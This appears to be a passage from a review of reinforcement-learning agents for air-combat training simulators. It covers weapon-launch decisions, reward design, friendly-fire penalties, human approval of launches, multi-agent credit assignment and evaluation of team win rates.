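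But readable rules can produce unpredictable behaviour. The flickering fighters used rules anyone could read, and Toubman points out that the way rules interact becomes hard to follow as a script grows. The rules also cover only what their writers foresaw, so trainees eventually learn them.

Networks can respond smoothly to situations that no one wrote a rule for and may discover tactics that no expert would suggest. This is most valuable in advanced training, where pilots want to be surprised. However, nobody can check a network by reading it, and testing can't cover every situation. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, list robustness in unequal fights among the field's persistent problems, which matters for training because instructors often make fights unequal on purpose.

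The readable model is the better choice for basic and procedural lessons, because students there need a repeatable opponent more than a highly skilled one. For mission training, the most promising option seems to be a hybrid in which a readable state machine decides when to attack, defend or leave, and frozen networks fly the manoeuvres. The instructor could then control the tactics without interpreting the networks, although their flying would still need testing. Fully learned opponents are best kept for experienced pilots, who are more likely to recognise nonsensical behaviour.

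## Teaching agents when to fire

It is hard to teach an agent when to fire because it cannot take back a missile, whereas it can correct an early turn a second later. The agent also carries few missiles, learns the result of each one long after launch, and may lose a fight through bad luck after a good shot. Many researchers avoid these difficulties by having the simulator fire automatically or by leaving missiles out. Pilots who train against the resulting agents get little practice against an opponent that has to decide when to fire.

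### Why firing is harder to learn than flying

In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation*, Jung, Son and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fly and fight in a simulated F-16. The agent makes ten decisions per second, or 1,800 steering decisions in a fight that lasts the full three minutes. It can launch only five missiles in that time, so it gets at least 360 times as much practice at steering as at launching.

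An untrained agent also wastes most of its launches. At each step, this agent chooses between a missile, the gun, a countermeasure and doing nothing. If it chose at random and the simulator allowed every launch, it would use up its five missiles in about two seconds on average and could learn nothing more about them for the rest of the fight. Jung and colleagues limit this waste by starting training without weapons and by blocking any launch without a valid lock on the target.

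Researchers can also make better use of the launches that occur in training. Gorton and colleagues mention that experience replay, which stores past decisions and trains the network on them again, could give extra weight to moments when an agent used a weapon. Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, store recordings of simulated fights and replay the more valuable ones more often.

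The delay between launch and result makes learning harder still, because decisions made while the missile is flying can change the result. For example, the agent may fire at a good moment and then turn away before it has finished guiding the missile. When the missile misses, training may make the agent less likely to fire in that position, even though the mistake was turning too soon.

### From detection to turning away

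A red fighter that meets an unknown aircraft beyond visual range first has to detect it. Its radar can find the aircraft, but the signal may also give the fighter away. The fighter then has to identify the aircraft, which could be an enemy, a friend or an airliner. Taking longer usually makes the identification more certain, but it also lets a possible enemy come closer.

Next, red judges whether the target is inside its weapons engagement zone. Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2025) explain in *PoKER* that this zone has several limits, which change with how both aircraft are flying. The outer limit is the greatest distance at which a missile can reach a target that does not evade. Inside a closer limit, the missile will probably hit even a target that tries hard to escape. Between the two, the result depends on what the target does after the launch, so the limits alone do not determine when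 a pilot should fire.

Dantas and colleagues try to fill this gap by estimating the probability of a kill. They simulate launches against targets that react in different ways and after different delays, convert each missile's miss distance into a chance of destroying the target, and train a model to predict that chance. Access to their missile model is restricted, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimates.

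Red must then fire or wait. Suppose, with invented figures, that a kill counts as +1 and being shot down as −1. If red fires now, it has a 40 per cent chance of a kill and a 10 per cent chance of being shot down, so its expected score is 0.30. If it waits, the chances rise to 70 and 35 per cent, and the score is slightly better, at 0.35. But against an opponent that shoots earlier, red's chance of being shot down if it waits might be 45 per cent. That lowers the score for waiting to 0.25, so red should fire now. An agent that has trained only against patient opponents would wait too long against this one.

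After the launch, red may have to support the missile by keeping its radar on the target and sending updates until the missile's own radar takes over. Meanwhile, red keeps flying roughly towards the enemy. Turning away before then is safer for red but makes the missile less likely to hit. A good launch therefore depends on whether red can support the missile without too much risk, which red has to judge before firing.

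### Rewards when hits depend on chance

A missile can miss after a good launch because the target outmanoeuvres it, a countermeasure works or the missile malfunctions, and it can hit after a poor launch. In *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) argue that such luck hinders learning because the reward then punishes good decisions and reinforces bad ones.

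Suppose one missile decides a fight, and a good shot hits 70 per cent of the time and a poor shot 30 per cent. The agent learns by dynamic scripting, using the weight formula from the group's 2014 experiment, in which a score of 1 adds 50 points to a rule's weight and a score of 0 subtracts 25. The table compares a win-or-lose reward with a reward equal to the probability of a hit.

| Shot | Result | Win-or-lose reward | Change in weight | Hit-probability reward | Change in weight |
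|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Hit | 1 | +50 | 0.7 | +20 |
| Good | Miss | 0 | −25 | 0.7 | +20 |
| Poor | Hit | 1 | +50 | 0.3 | −20 |
| Poor | Miss | 0 | −25 | 0.3 | −20 |

With the win-or-lose reward, the rule behind a good shot loses 25 points if the shot misses. If the agent tries the good shot and the poor shot once each, the good shot gets the higher reward only 49 per cent of the time. The rewards are equal 42 per cent of the time, and the poor shot gets the higher reward the other 9 per cent of the time.

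More practice reduces the effect of luck. After ten tries of each, the good shot has more hits 95 per cent of the time. But the agent would need more than 130 tries of each to tell a 60 per cent shot from a 50 per cent shot as reliably. With the hit-probability reward, one try of each is enough if the probabilities are correct.

A fight may involve several missiles, so Toubman and colleagues divide a maximum reward of 1 between them in the order in which they arrive. If P_k is the hit probability of the k-th missile, the agent that fired it receives

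$$r_k = P_k\left(1 - \sum_{j<k} r_j\right)$$

If two missiles have hit probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the agent earns 0.7 for the first and 0.15 for the second, which is half of the remaining 0.3. The total of 0.85 equals the chance that at least one missile hits, if their results are independent. The first missile brings most of the reward because it may decide the fight.

The researchers tested this reward with two learning fighters against one scripted opponent. They compared it with a win-or-lose reward and with a reward they had used before, based on expert knowledge. Winning made up three-quarters of the expert reward, and the length of the fight and the use of missiles made up an eighth each. The simulated missiles did no damage, so a fight could continue after a hit. The side that hit first counted as the winner.

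For each combination of reward and enemy tactic, the agents trained for 150 runs of 100 fights each, or 300 runs if they were still improving. The last two columns show how much better the agents did with the hit-probability reward once their performance had levelled off.

| Opponent's tactic | Fights until performance levelled off | Gain over win-or-lose reward | Gain over expert reward |
|---|---|---|---|
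| Patrols and attacks when it detects the pair | 40 | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| Also evades missiles | 150 | 15.0% | 18.1% |
| Fires only from close range | 50 | 12.4% | 19.4% |
| Changes between these tactics when it loses | 100 | 11.0% | 15.1% |

The pair's win rate against the evading opponent rose from around 30 per cent to over 70 per cent. Against three of the four tactics, the expert reward did worse than rewarding only wins, so adding expert knowledge to a reward does not always help.

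With 150 runs for each combination, the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But the test was unusually favourable to the new reward, because the agents learned from the same hit probability that the simulator used to decide whether each missile hit. That probability fell linearly with the distance the missile had flown. For a realistic missile, no developer would know the exact probability.

If the formula is wrong, the agent could keep taking poor shots. Suppose it gives a certain shot a 70 per cent chance of hitting, but students evade the shot so often that the true figure is 30 per cent. An agent with a win-or-lose reward would eventually learn to avoid the shot, but one with the hit-probability reward would keep taking it because misses don't affect its reward. Developers who use this method should regularly compare predicted hits with actual ones.

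### What simplified weapons hide

In BVR Gym, one of the open environments described earlier, missiles fire automatically, so the agent doesn't decide when to shoot. It can learn to reach a good firing position, but it can't learn to hold its fire to save its last missile or to wait until it has identified the target.

Sun and Tan let agents in BVR Sim choose whether to fire, but by default the simulator picks the target and the missile. Their environment can penalise duplicate launches, and an agent can respond by holding its fire but not by assigning the missile to a different enemy. The environment also models electronic warfare and countermeasures only incompletely, so an agent gets little practice at deciding whether to trust its radar.

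Other simulators include weapons but give them fixed hit probabilities. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) simulates two-dimensional fights in which a cannon has a 70 or 85 per cent chance of destroying an aircraft inside its zone, depending on the type of aircraft shooting. A rocket destroys any aircraft it reaches. The cannon is as likely to destroy a target at the edge of its zone as one at the centre, so the agent has no reason to wait for a better shot.

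Aircraft in a later three-dimensional simulation from the same Swiss group are armed only with cannon. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, left out missiles because long-range guided weapons could defeat the purpose of a dogfight. That choice is sensible for studying close combat, and they say long-range weapons need further work.

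But the cannon is far from realistic. An aircraft under fire inside the zone has an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed at each simulation step, which lasts a hundredth of a second. After three steps under continuous fire, its chance of survival is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Whoever first gets the opponent into the zone and fires will almost certainly win. The simulation doesn't include badly aimed bursts, so a student facing this agent could not learn to escape one.

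### Agents that control their own launches

Some recent agents do decide when to launch. Jung and colleagues' agent first chooses whether to use a missile, the gun or a countermeasure, and then chooses a manoeuvre to match. This order matters because a missile in their simulation works only if the agent keeps its lock on the target after launch. During training, the method learns which manoeuvres tend to follow each choice and sorts them into a limited set of tactical patterns.

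The table gives the percentage of fights in which the agent eliminated its opponent, averaged over five training runs. The last column shows the best result from four earlier methods.

| Opponent and starting position | Jung and colleagues | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Simple script, no weapons; agent starts behind it | 94.8 | 87.8 |
| More capable script; neutral start | 90.8 | 77.6 |
| Learned opponent with weapons; neutral start | 76.8 | 65.4 |

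The agent achieved this without using more missiles per kill than the two strongest earlier methods. It is less certain which part of the design helped, because results varied by several points between training runs even when the design stayed the same. Success against the learned opponent fell to 73.6 per cent when the researchers removed one of the two main components, and to 70.8 per cent when they removed the other. The opponents stayed fixed throughout training and testing, so the agent may have learned their particular weaknesses. All the missiles were short-range, so the tests left out most of the problem of supporting a missile over a long distance.

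*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) combines recordings of expert flying with reinforcement learning. Its agent trained with a single missile and achieved a hit rate of up to 100 per cent in a simulated dogfight. Hits per launch can be misleading on their own, because an agent that fires in only ten of 100 fights and hits each time also scores 100 per cent. A training centre would also need to know how often the agent passed up a good shot.

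Launching is also one of the commands available to agents in team combat. Li and colleagues' agents choose from ten commands in combat beyond visual range, and the agents in *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) choose from 12. Liu and colleagues report a win rate of 87 per cent. The whole team shares a win, so the win rate is a poor measure of any one agent's shooting, and dividing credit within a team is a separate problem.

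Li and colleagues use reward shaping, with a small reward at each step for pointing the aircraft's nose at a nearby enemy. After weighting, a win is worth 300 points and a step in the ideal position is worth almost 0.4. Without discounting, about 750 such steps would be worth as much as a win. This could discourage the agent from turning away after a launch. A penalty for incoming missiles encourages it to turn away, but only once the enemy has fired. Neither team's reward includes a direct penalty for wasting a missile.

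### Rules of engagement and friendly fire

Rules of engagement are orders on when, and against whom, forces may use weapons. Most of these agents never have to apply them. Liu and colleagues' simulation presents every other aircraft to the agent as an ally or an enemy, with no category for an airliner or an unidentified contact. Neither Liu and colleagues' reward nor Li and colleagues' includes a penalty for hitting an ally. A win rate from such a simulation does not measure whether the agent would shoot at the right aircraft.

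Developers could add a hard limit that blocks launches, as they can for other actions, unless the target is identified as hostile and no friendly aircraft is in the way. This rule depends on accurate information. If the identification software is right about 95 per cent of the aircraft it calls hostile, one in 20 of the targets the rule permits is not hostile. A friendly aircraft may also fly close to the target after the missile has been launched.

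A hard limit can also prevent the agent from learning to hold its fire. In Jung and colleagues' simulation, the agent receives no penalty for a blocked launch, so it can keep trying to fire. If developers treated friendly targets in the same way, training would not discourage the agent from aiming at them, and it might shoot at them in another simulator that lacked the block. A small penalty for each blocked attempt would discourage such attempts, and instructors could use a log of them to see how often the agent relied on the block.

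Penalties treat friendly fire as a cost that the agent weighs against the benefits of shooting. In Selmonaj and colleagues' two-dimensional fights, an agent loses 2 points for destroying a friend and gains between 1 and 2 for destroying an enemy. Suppose a kill is worth 1.5 and a shot has a 60 per cent chance of hitting the enemy and a 30 per cent chance of hitting a friend. The expected score is

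$$0.6 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.3$$

so the agent should fire. It should hold back only if the risk to the friend is above 45 per cent. To lower that threshold to 1 per cent, the penalty would have to be 90 points. But an untrained agent that fires at random would then suffer such large losses that it might learn never to fire at all.

The researchers saw a milder form of this trade-off when they also took 2 points from the friendly aircraft that was hit. The agents destroyed fewer friendly aircraft, but more fights ended in a draw. They kept the original penalty and concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. That choice makes sense if the aim is to win simulated fights, but not if an instructor wants a safe wingman. The researchers' upper policy, which assigns targets and tells aircraft when to attack or escape, has no friendly-fire penalty.

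Errors in a formula can also reward the wrong behaviour. The kill reward in the same paper is meant to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but the formula as printed gives a larger reward for a kill when the agent has less ammunition left. An agent could therefore gain by firing extra shots before making the kill.

A separate approval step lets the agent propose a launch while a person or another program decides whether to allow it. This separates the decision to shoot from the agent's goal of winning, but approval takes time. If an instructor needs ten seconds to decide, a good shot may become a poor one, or a friendly aircraft may move into the line of fire. An instructor supervising four red fighters with four missiles each could face 16 requests in a few minutes and might start approving them without checking each one.

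The agent also has to practise having its requests to fire refused. No person can answer these requests in millions of training fights, so developers would need a program to stand in for the instructor. If that program approved everything, the agent would never learn what to do after a refusal and might keep flying towards the enemy while waiting for permission.

For training simulators, it seems best to combine a hard limit against firing at known friends and civilians, a penalty for trying to break it, and human approval in exercises where clearance to fire is part of the lesson. Developers should test these controls with scenarios designed to cause mistakes, such as an airliner crossing behind the target, a friend with a faulty identification signal, or a refusal of clearance at the last moment. They should count violations separately from wins. These simulations cannot settle the policy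 question of whether a real aircraft should ever fire without human approval.

### What trainees may learn from simulated shots

Trainees may copy or adapt to the way a simulated agent fires, even though its missiles harm nobody. Suppose a learned wingman often fires past the student's aircraft without consequence because the simulator does not model friendly fire. The student may come to see this as normal, or learn to rely on shots that a human wingman would refuse to take. A wingman that never waits for a target to be identified before firing sets a similar example.

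Students can pick up bad habits from opponents too. If red always fires as soon as a target enters its zone, students may learn to turn away at that moment and be unprepared for an enemy that waits. If red's missiles never fail, students may give up on defences that sometimes work. As with habits from scripted opponents, the size of the risk is unknown, but an instructor can easily reduce it by explaining the simulator's weapon rules before the exercise.

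Luck can also mislead instructors when they judge a student. Toubman and colleagues suggest that their hit-probability reward may be useful for scoring people. A student who waits for a good position, identifies the target and fires with a 70 per cent chance of hitting has made a sound decision even if the missile misses. An instructor who counts only kills in the debriefing would mark that student below one who took a reckless shot with a 30 per cent chance and happened to hit.

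## Agents that fight in teams

Luck can make a good shot look like a mistake, and a wingman's actions can also mislead a learning agent about its own. A fighter may fly badly in a fight that its wingman wins, or it may make the win possible by drawing the enemy's fire, even though it is shot down. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in a shared environment, has to handle both cases.

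### From one learner to several

The usual model of team combat is a Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process to several decision-makers. In the version that Selmonaj and colleagues use for three-dimensional dogfights, the main elements are

$$\left(\mathcal{N},\; S,\; \{A^i\},\; \{O^i\},\; T,\; \{R^i\},\; \gamma\right)$$

Here 𝒩 is the set of agents, and S, T and γ are the states, transition function and discount factor, as before. Each agent i has its own actions Aⁱ, its own observations Oⁱ, which reveal only part of the state, and its own reward Rⁱ. The next state depends on what all the agents do at once, so agent i has to solve

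$$\max_{\pi^i} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^i(s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n) \;\Big|\; \pi^i, \pi^{-i}\right]$$

where π⁻ⁱ stands for the policies of all the other agents. If only one agent learns, those policies stay fixed and count as part of the environment. If several learn at once, they keep changing, and what an agent has learned can go out of date.

In an example with invented figures, a red leader can attack from the front, which succeeds 35 per cent of the time, or from the flank. The flank attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time if the wingman keeps the enemy busy and 20 per cent if not. Early in training the wingman does so in half of all fights, so flanking succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the leader learns to prefer it. The wingman then learns that it survives longer by staying away, and keeps the enemy busy in only one fight in ten. Flanking now succeeds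 24 per cent of the time, so the leader has to unlearn a preference that was correct when it formed. The leader's new behaviour will in turn change what is best for the wingman.

The number of joint choices also grows quickly with team size. Each agent in the simulation of Liu and colleagues chooses from 12 commands, so a pair has 144 joint choices at every step and a team of ten would have about 62 billion. Researchers limit the problem by giving all aircraft of the same type one shared policy, so that each aircraft learns from the experience of all. But two aircraft with the same policy and similar observations tend to do the same thing, which makes it hard for them to divide up work. Liu and colleagues therefore also give the shared policy each aircraft's identity number and role, such as "leader" or "supporter".

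### Who earned the result

Liu and colleagues show a fight in which the supporter flies on towards the enemy to draw fire while the leader circles round and attacks from the side. To see why this is hard to learn, suppose a red pair fights a blue pair, a kill counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and only the leader scores kills. The table gives invented averages over many fights for two choices the supporter could make.

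| Supporter's choice | Kills by the leader | Leader's losses | Supporter's losses | Supporter's own reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act as bait | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | **0.8** |
| Hang back | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | **−0.1** | 0.1 |

If the supporter receives only its own reward, it learns to hang back, and the team loses its best tactic, baiting. Giving both aircraft the team reward makes baiting score better on average, but the difference shows only over many fights. In any one fight, the team reward can be anything from −2 to +2, depending mostly on what the leader and the enemy do. If the supporter hangs back and the leader wins alone, training still rewards the supporter for hanging back.

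The benefit of one supporter's baiting is harder to detect in a larger team. If every aircraft adds a similar amount of independent luck to the team's result, the number of fights needed to detect that benefit grows in proportion to team size, so a team of ten would need five times as many fights as a pair.

In their earlier two-dimensional simulation, Selmonaj and colleagues tried a compromise in which each agent received its own reward plus half of its teammates' rewards. In the example above, this would give the supporter 0.2 for baiting and 0.0 for hanging back, just enough to favour baiting. In the experiment, however, teams trained with shared rewards did worse in testing than teams trained with either of the other rewards tried. Each team mixed agile aircraft carrying rockets with slower ones that had only a cannon, and sharing led the rocket carriers to earn more in training and the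 cannon aircraft less. The researchers suspect that it produced "lazy agents", which contribute little because their teammates earn the reward for them.

They went back to individual rewards, which suited close fights in which every aircraft could score its own kills. Individual rewards are not better in general, because an agent that takes the full penalty for its own loss and gets nothing for a teammate's kill has no reason to act as bait.

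A more precise method compares the team's result with how it would have done if one agent had acted differently. In the table, the supporter's credit for baiting is 0.7, the difference between 0.8 and 0.1. A simulator could measure this by rerunning each fight with a different choice, but that would take far too long for every agent and every decision, so training algorithms estimate the differences instead.

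### Training together and flying apart

The most common arrangement for these estimates is centralised training with decentralised execution, which builds on the actor-critic methods described earlier. During training, the critic receives information from the whole fight, including what every agent sees and sometimes what every agent does. The actor, which flies the aircraft, receives only what that aircraft could observe. After training, developers discard the critic, and each actor flies its aircraft using only that aircraft's observations.

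If the supporter's radar shows two blue fighters turning towards it, the situation looks bad from its own observations alone. The critic also has information that the leader is approaching unseen from the side, so it can give the position a high value before anyone has fired. If the agents' actions are inputs too, the critic can compare "bait while the leader flanks" with "hang back while the leader flanks". It can also attribute a changed result to a teammate's different behaviour, which makes learning easier in a shifting environment.

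The two-dimensional Swiss study compared this arrangement with two others in fights of three against three. Agents with entirely separate networks learned almost as well but did worse when tested. A single network that controlled the whole team did worse in both training and testing, probably because it had to deal with every combination of actions. The ranking was less clear for the upper policy, which gives the aircraft their tasks. The best version with a shared policy won 63.7 per cent of its fights, and the best with one network for the whole team won 60.6 per cent. A single network also works only for the team size it was built for.

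Developers have to check that each aircraft's actor uses only local observations. Liu and colleagues write that their actors rely strictly on such observations, but their printed formula for the actor includes a summary calculated from the global state. If the code follows the formula, each aircraft uses information that its own sensors did not collect. Students would then face a red pair that acts as if it could detect every aircraft.

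Agents can also observe too little to cooperate. In the two-against-two study by Li and colleagues from May 2026, each agent receives 19 numbers describing itself, the nearest enemy and the nearest incoming missile, and none describing its teammate. The agents can still learn habits that work well in pairs, but neither can tell that the other has run out of missiles or is already attacking the same aircraft.

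Liu and colleagues do give their agents information about allies, and they add an exercise in choosing targets. During training, the network has to name the best enemy to attack, and a formula supplies the right answer. The formula picks the enemy j with the lowest score for agent i:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = d_{ij} - \alpha_1 L^{ij}_{\text{own}} + \alpha_2 L^{ij}_{\text{enemy}} - \alpha_3 M_j$$

Here d is the distance, the two L terms indicate whether either aircraft has a radar lock on the other, and M is the number of friendly missiles already tracking that enemy. Suppose one enemy is 40 km away and another 45 km, with no radar locks, and each friendly missile lowers the score by 10 km. If one missile is already tracking the farther enemy, that enemy's score falls to 35 km and it becomes the preferred target.

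The paper presents the resulting concentrated fire as emergent behaviour. The agents received no explicit reward for it, but the formula trains them to prefer enemies that a teammate has already fired at. It may also train them to waste missiles on an aircraft that the first shot would have destroyed. The penalty for duplicate launches that Sun and Tan offer in BVR Sim discourages such repeat shots.

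### Teammates that send messages

A decade before these studies, Dutch researchers gave their agents a simpler way to coordinate. In the 2014 experiment with two learning fighters against one defender, Toubman and colleagues added messages to dynamic scripting. Whenever a fighter applied one of its ordinary combat rules, it also sent its teammate a message stating the intention behind the rule, such as "evading". The researchers also added rules for responding to these messages, and the algorithm learned which of these rules were worth using.

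Over the whole learning period, the pair with messages was about 20 per cent more effective, in relative terms, than a pair without them. Once performance had levelled off, its win rate was ten percentage points higher. The pair with messages also learned faster against a defender that kept changing its tactics, reaching a 50 per cent win rate after an average of 48 encounters, compared with 84 for the pair without them. But against a defender that fired only at close range, the pair with messages took longer to reach an 80 per cent win rate, needing 64 encounters rather than 33, perhaps because the algorithm had extra rules to search through.

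It is unclear how much of the gain came from communication itself. Toubman and colleagues say the communicating pair did better mainly because it had more evasive rules available. An encounter counted as lost if either fighter was hit, so extra ways to evade were useful with or without messages. A fairer test would have given the silent pair the same evasive moves, triggered by something other than messages.

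The researchers adopted that strict definition of a loss because of the credit problem. They considered scoring a partial win when one fighter was lost and the survivor destroyed the defender, but could not find a correct way to update both fighters' rules. As a result, a tactic that sacrificed one aircraft could not count as a success.

The learned teamwork was at least easy to interpret, because an instructor would recognise it as one pilot coming to another's aid. The lead fighter's preferred rule was to turn towards an enemy when its wingman reported evading that enemy, and the rule's average weight rose from 50 to 179.

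### The Swiss commander

The Swiss agents of 2025 coordinate through a hierarchy. Selmonaj and colleagues first trained three skills for each of two aircraft, the F-16 and the older, slower A-4 Skyhawk. Training rewarded *engage* for getting behind an enemy, *attack* for destroying it, and *defend* for increasing the distance from it. Each skill is a separate neural network that operates the aircraft's controls.

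The researchers trained the skills in one-against-one fights, in four stages. In the first stage the opponent flew to random places, and in the second it pursued the agent and fired at it. In the third the agent fought itself (self-play), and in the fourth it fought a random mixture of the skills from the third stage (league play). The researchers then froze the skills and trained a commander policy for each aircraft type in three-against-three fights. For each aircraft, the commander observes that aircraft, its two nearest opponents and its nearest friendly aircraft, and selects one of the three skills for a short time.

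The table shows the results of 1,000 fights at each team size. One commander trained with a multi-agent form of PPO, and the other with MA-SPO, a variant that penalises large policy changes instead of clipping them. The last column is for a single network without separate skills.

| Team sizes | Wins, MA-SPO commander | Wins, PPO commander | Wins, no hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 90% | 88% | 0% |
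| 5 against 5 | 87% | 82% | 0% |
| 10 against 10 | 83% | 80% | 0% |

The zeros exaggerate the value of the hierarchy because the single network had to learn to fly and fight against strong opponents from the start, without the easier stages used to train the skills. Selmonaj and colleagues did not test the hierarchy, the gradual training and the league play separately, so the comparison shows only that the three together work far better than none of them.

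The group's best-known result is the 80 per cent win rate in fights of ten against ten, which Selmonaj, Schneider and colleagues repeat in their paper on fights with people. The opponents flew the same kind of trained skills as the agents, but they had no commander and chose among the skills at random, at fixed rates. Selmonaj, Schneider and colleagues give the rates as 40 per cent attack, 40 per cent engage and 20 per cent defend. According to the longer paper, those were the rates in training, and the opponents in the test attacked 70 per cent of the time, engaged 20 per cent and defended 10 per cent.

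At the test rates, an opponent with an enemy right behind it would choose to defend only one time in ten, the same as if nobody were near. The win rate therefore measures the advantage of choosing skills to fit the situation over choosing them at random. A human pilot would also choose to fit the situation, coordinate with teammates and adjust after a defeat. People might lose to these agents too, especially in a simulation where a cannon destroys its target almost at once, but the experiment included no human opponents.

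The result does show that the commander still works in teams much larger than those it trained in. This is probably because it observes only a few aircraft, so it treats a fight of ten against ten as many small fights. The system is therefore easy to enlarge, but it cannot plan a single attack by all ten aircraft, such as sending four to distract the enemy while six fly around them. Its reward also has no term for helping a teammate.

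Giving a commander more information can make it perform worse. In the two-dimensional version, the best commander that saw two enemies for each aircraft won 63.7 per cent of three-against-three fights. When the researchers let it see and choose among three, it won 48.2 per cent. They suggest that having fewer enemies to consider made the commander's task simpler.

### What a team's win rate measures

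A team's win rate depends on its opponents, and there may be no single best team. Suppose three red tactics have the following invented chances of beating one another.

| Tactic | Against rush | Against spread | Against bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush: both attack the nearest enemy | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Spread: attack from two sides | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Bait: one distracts, one flanks | 70% | 30% | 50% |

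Of three team tactics, rush usually beats spread, spread usually beats bait, and bait usually beats rush. Against one opponent of each kind, each tactic wins half its fights. Against a pool of eight rushing teams and one of each other kind, bait wins 64 per cent of its fights and spread wins 36 per cent. Bait usually loses to spread, but someone who saw only those two figures would think it was much the better tactic.

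Self-play can repeat such a cycle forever. An agent that fights only its latest version may learn bait to beat rush, then spread to beat bait, then rush again to beat spread, winning more often each time without getting any better. Selmonaj and colleagues call this danger cyclic overfitting and cite it as a reason for league play.

Li and colleagues trained their agents against a pool of up to 50 earlier policies for a similar reason. The pool began with a scripted expert, and the training program rated each opponent's difficulty by how often that opponent beat the script. The program then mostly chose opponents near a target difficulty, which it raised as the agents improved. The agents' win rate settled at about 90 per cent.

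The researchers also trained a version without this curriculum, against opponents of fixed difficulty. This version also had a high win rate, which they attributed to overfitting to a single strategy. A reader who compared only the training curves could easily have picked the wrong agent.

A single difficulty score for each opponent in the pool cannot represent cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An opponent that usually loses to the script but beats the learning agents would count as easy, so the agents would meet it less and less often as training went on.

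Round-robin tournaments, in which every team meets every other, can reveal circles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Liu and colleagues ran such a tournament among their own method and several other learning methods, with 200 fights per pairing. Their team beat every rival, so it was not part of a circle within that group. It won 69.9 per cent of its fights on average, well below its peak of 87 per cent in training. The lower figure is the better guide to how the team would do against unfamiliar opponents, although the rivals had all learned in the same simulator.

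The table summarises how far each study went beyond its training conditions.

| Study | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selmonaj and colleagues, two dimensions, fighting skill only | 2 against 2 | Previous version of the same skill, up to 5 against 5 | Win rate steady, rising slightly with team size |
| Selmonaj and colleagues, three dimensions | Skills 1 against 1, commander 3 against 3 | Frozen skills in a new random mix, up to 10 against 10 | 80 to 83% wins at the largest size |
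| Li and colleagues | 2 against 2, opponent pool | Other learned teams, 1,000 fights each | Clear advantage over the other teams |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 against 2 | Other learned teams, 200 fights for each pairing | 69.9% wins on average |
| Sun and Tan | 2 against 2 | None of the finished team policies | Reward rose during training |

No study in the table combines unfamiliar opponents with a new team size, and every test had equal numbers on both sides. Instructors often want unequal fights, so a training centre would have to test those itself.

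BVR Sim, published in August 2026 and listed in the last row, is a promising tool for such tests because it can mix different aircraft and weapons in one fight and is fast enough for large teams. Sun and Tan used it to train pairs of aircraft with two standard multi-agent algorithms, but ran each only once and describe the runs as a check that the software works with such methods. The rising reward is not evidence of teamwork, since it could rise just because each aircraft learned to fight better alone.

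A team can also win while some of its members behave badly. In the three-dimensional Swiss tests, a team wins when it has destroyed every opponent, however many aircraft it has lost. When time runs out, Li and colleagues give the win to the side with more surviving aircraft, so a pair could score one kill and then run away until the end. A student learns little from flying against such a pair, and may learn something harmful from flying with a wingman that leaves after the first kill.

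Testers could check how much each agent contributes by replacing one agent at a time with an aircraft that flies straight ahead. If the team's win rate hardly changes, the replaced agent was contributing almost nothing. For each aircraft, testers should also report losses, missiles fired at targets that were already doomed, and time spent supporting a threatened teammate.

Models that predict the winner might help testers find the important moments in a long fight. Li and Castor (2026), in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, studied simulated two-against-two intercepts by agents from a US military research programme. According to DARPA's *AIR*, the programme aims to develop AI tactics for groups of crewed and uncrewed aircraft fighting beyond visual range. Li and Castor trained models to predict the winner from 53 features, such as distances, heights and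 available missiles. One model was right 87.8 per cent of the time a minute into the fight.

If the predicted winner suddenly changes, something important has probably just happened, and an instructor can replay that moment. An unexpected win may indicate a new tactic or a flaw in the simulator. The model's accuracy should be compared with that of always picking the side that wins most often. If one side won 80 per cent of the fights, always picking it would be right 80 per cent of the time. Even an accurate prediction doesn't identify which aircraft made the mistake.

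### When one of the team is human

Agents that train together can develop conventions that no human knows. Suppose two red agents have learned that the aircraft on the left always attacks the enemy on the left, while a human wingman has learned that the leader attacks the nearest enemy and the wingman attacks the other. Either convention works when both aircraft follow it. But if an agent leads from the left and the nearest enemy is on the right, the human expects the agent to go right and so goes left. Both then chase the enemy on the left, and nobody covers the other one.

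Something like this happened in the Swedish experiment mentioned earlier, in which a person flew one of three defending aircraft. The agents had trained with a centralised critic and a shared team reward. Three simulator engineers flew five runs each. Two were experienced pilots, but none was a fighter pilot. To succeed, the team had to get within 5 km of all three intruders in two minutes.

The participants' main complaint was that when they and an agent headed for the same intruder, the agent might fail to notice and switch to another. People resolved such conflicts faster. The mixed teams still did as well as teams of agents alone, but 15 runs are too few for a precise comparison. Their 12 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 52 and 96 per cent.

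The researchers suggested having the agent choose an intruder to pursue, instead of only a rate of turn. The agent could then send its choice to the human's display and receive the human's choice. This seems the most useful single change, because each could check the other's target instead of guessing it. The participants thought text or spoken messages about other pilots' targets would also help.

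Another suggestion was to draw each agent's teammates at random from a varied population before every training fight. An agent that keeps getting new partners cannot rely on a private convention. The researchers did not test this, and a population of agents may still lack habits that are common among people.

Speech is a further obstacle, because a synthetic wingman has to recognise a radio call, work out which aircraft it refers to and act on it in time. The Swedish pilots thought this was easier to handle than ordinary conversation because radio calls in air combat are short and follow a set protocol. One of them proposed, as a simpler minimum, that a synthetic aircraft should respond believably to every order a pilot can send over the tactical data link.

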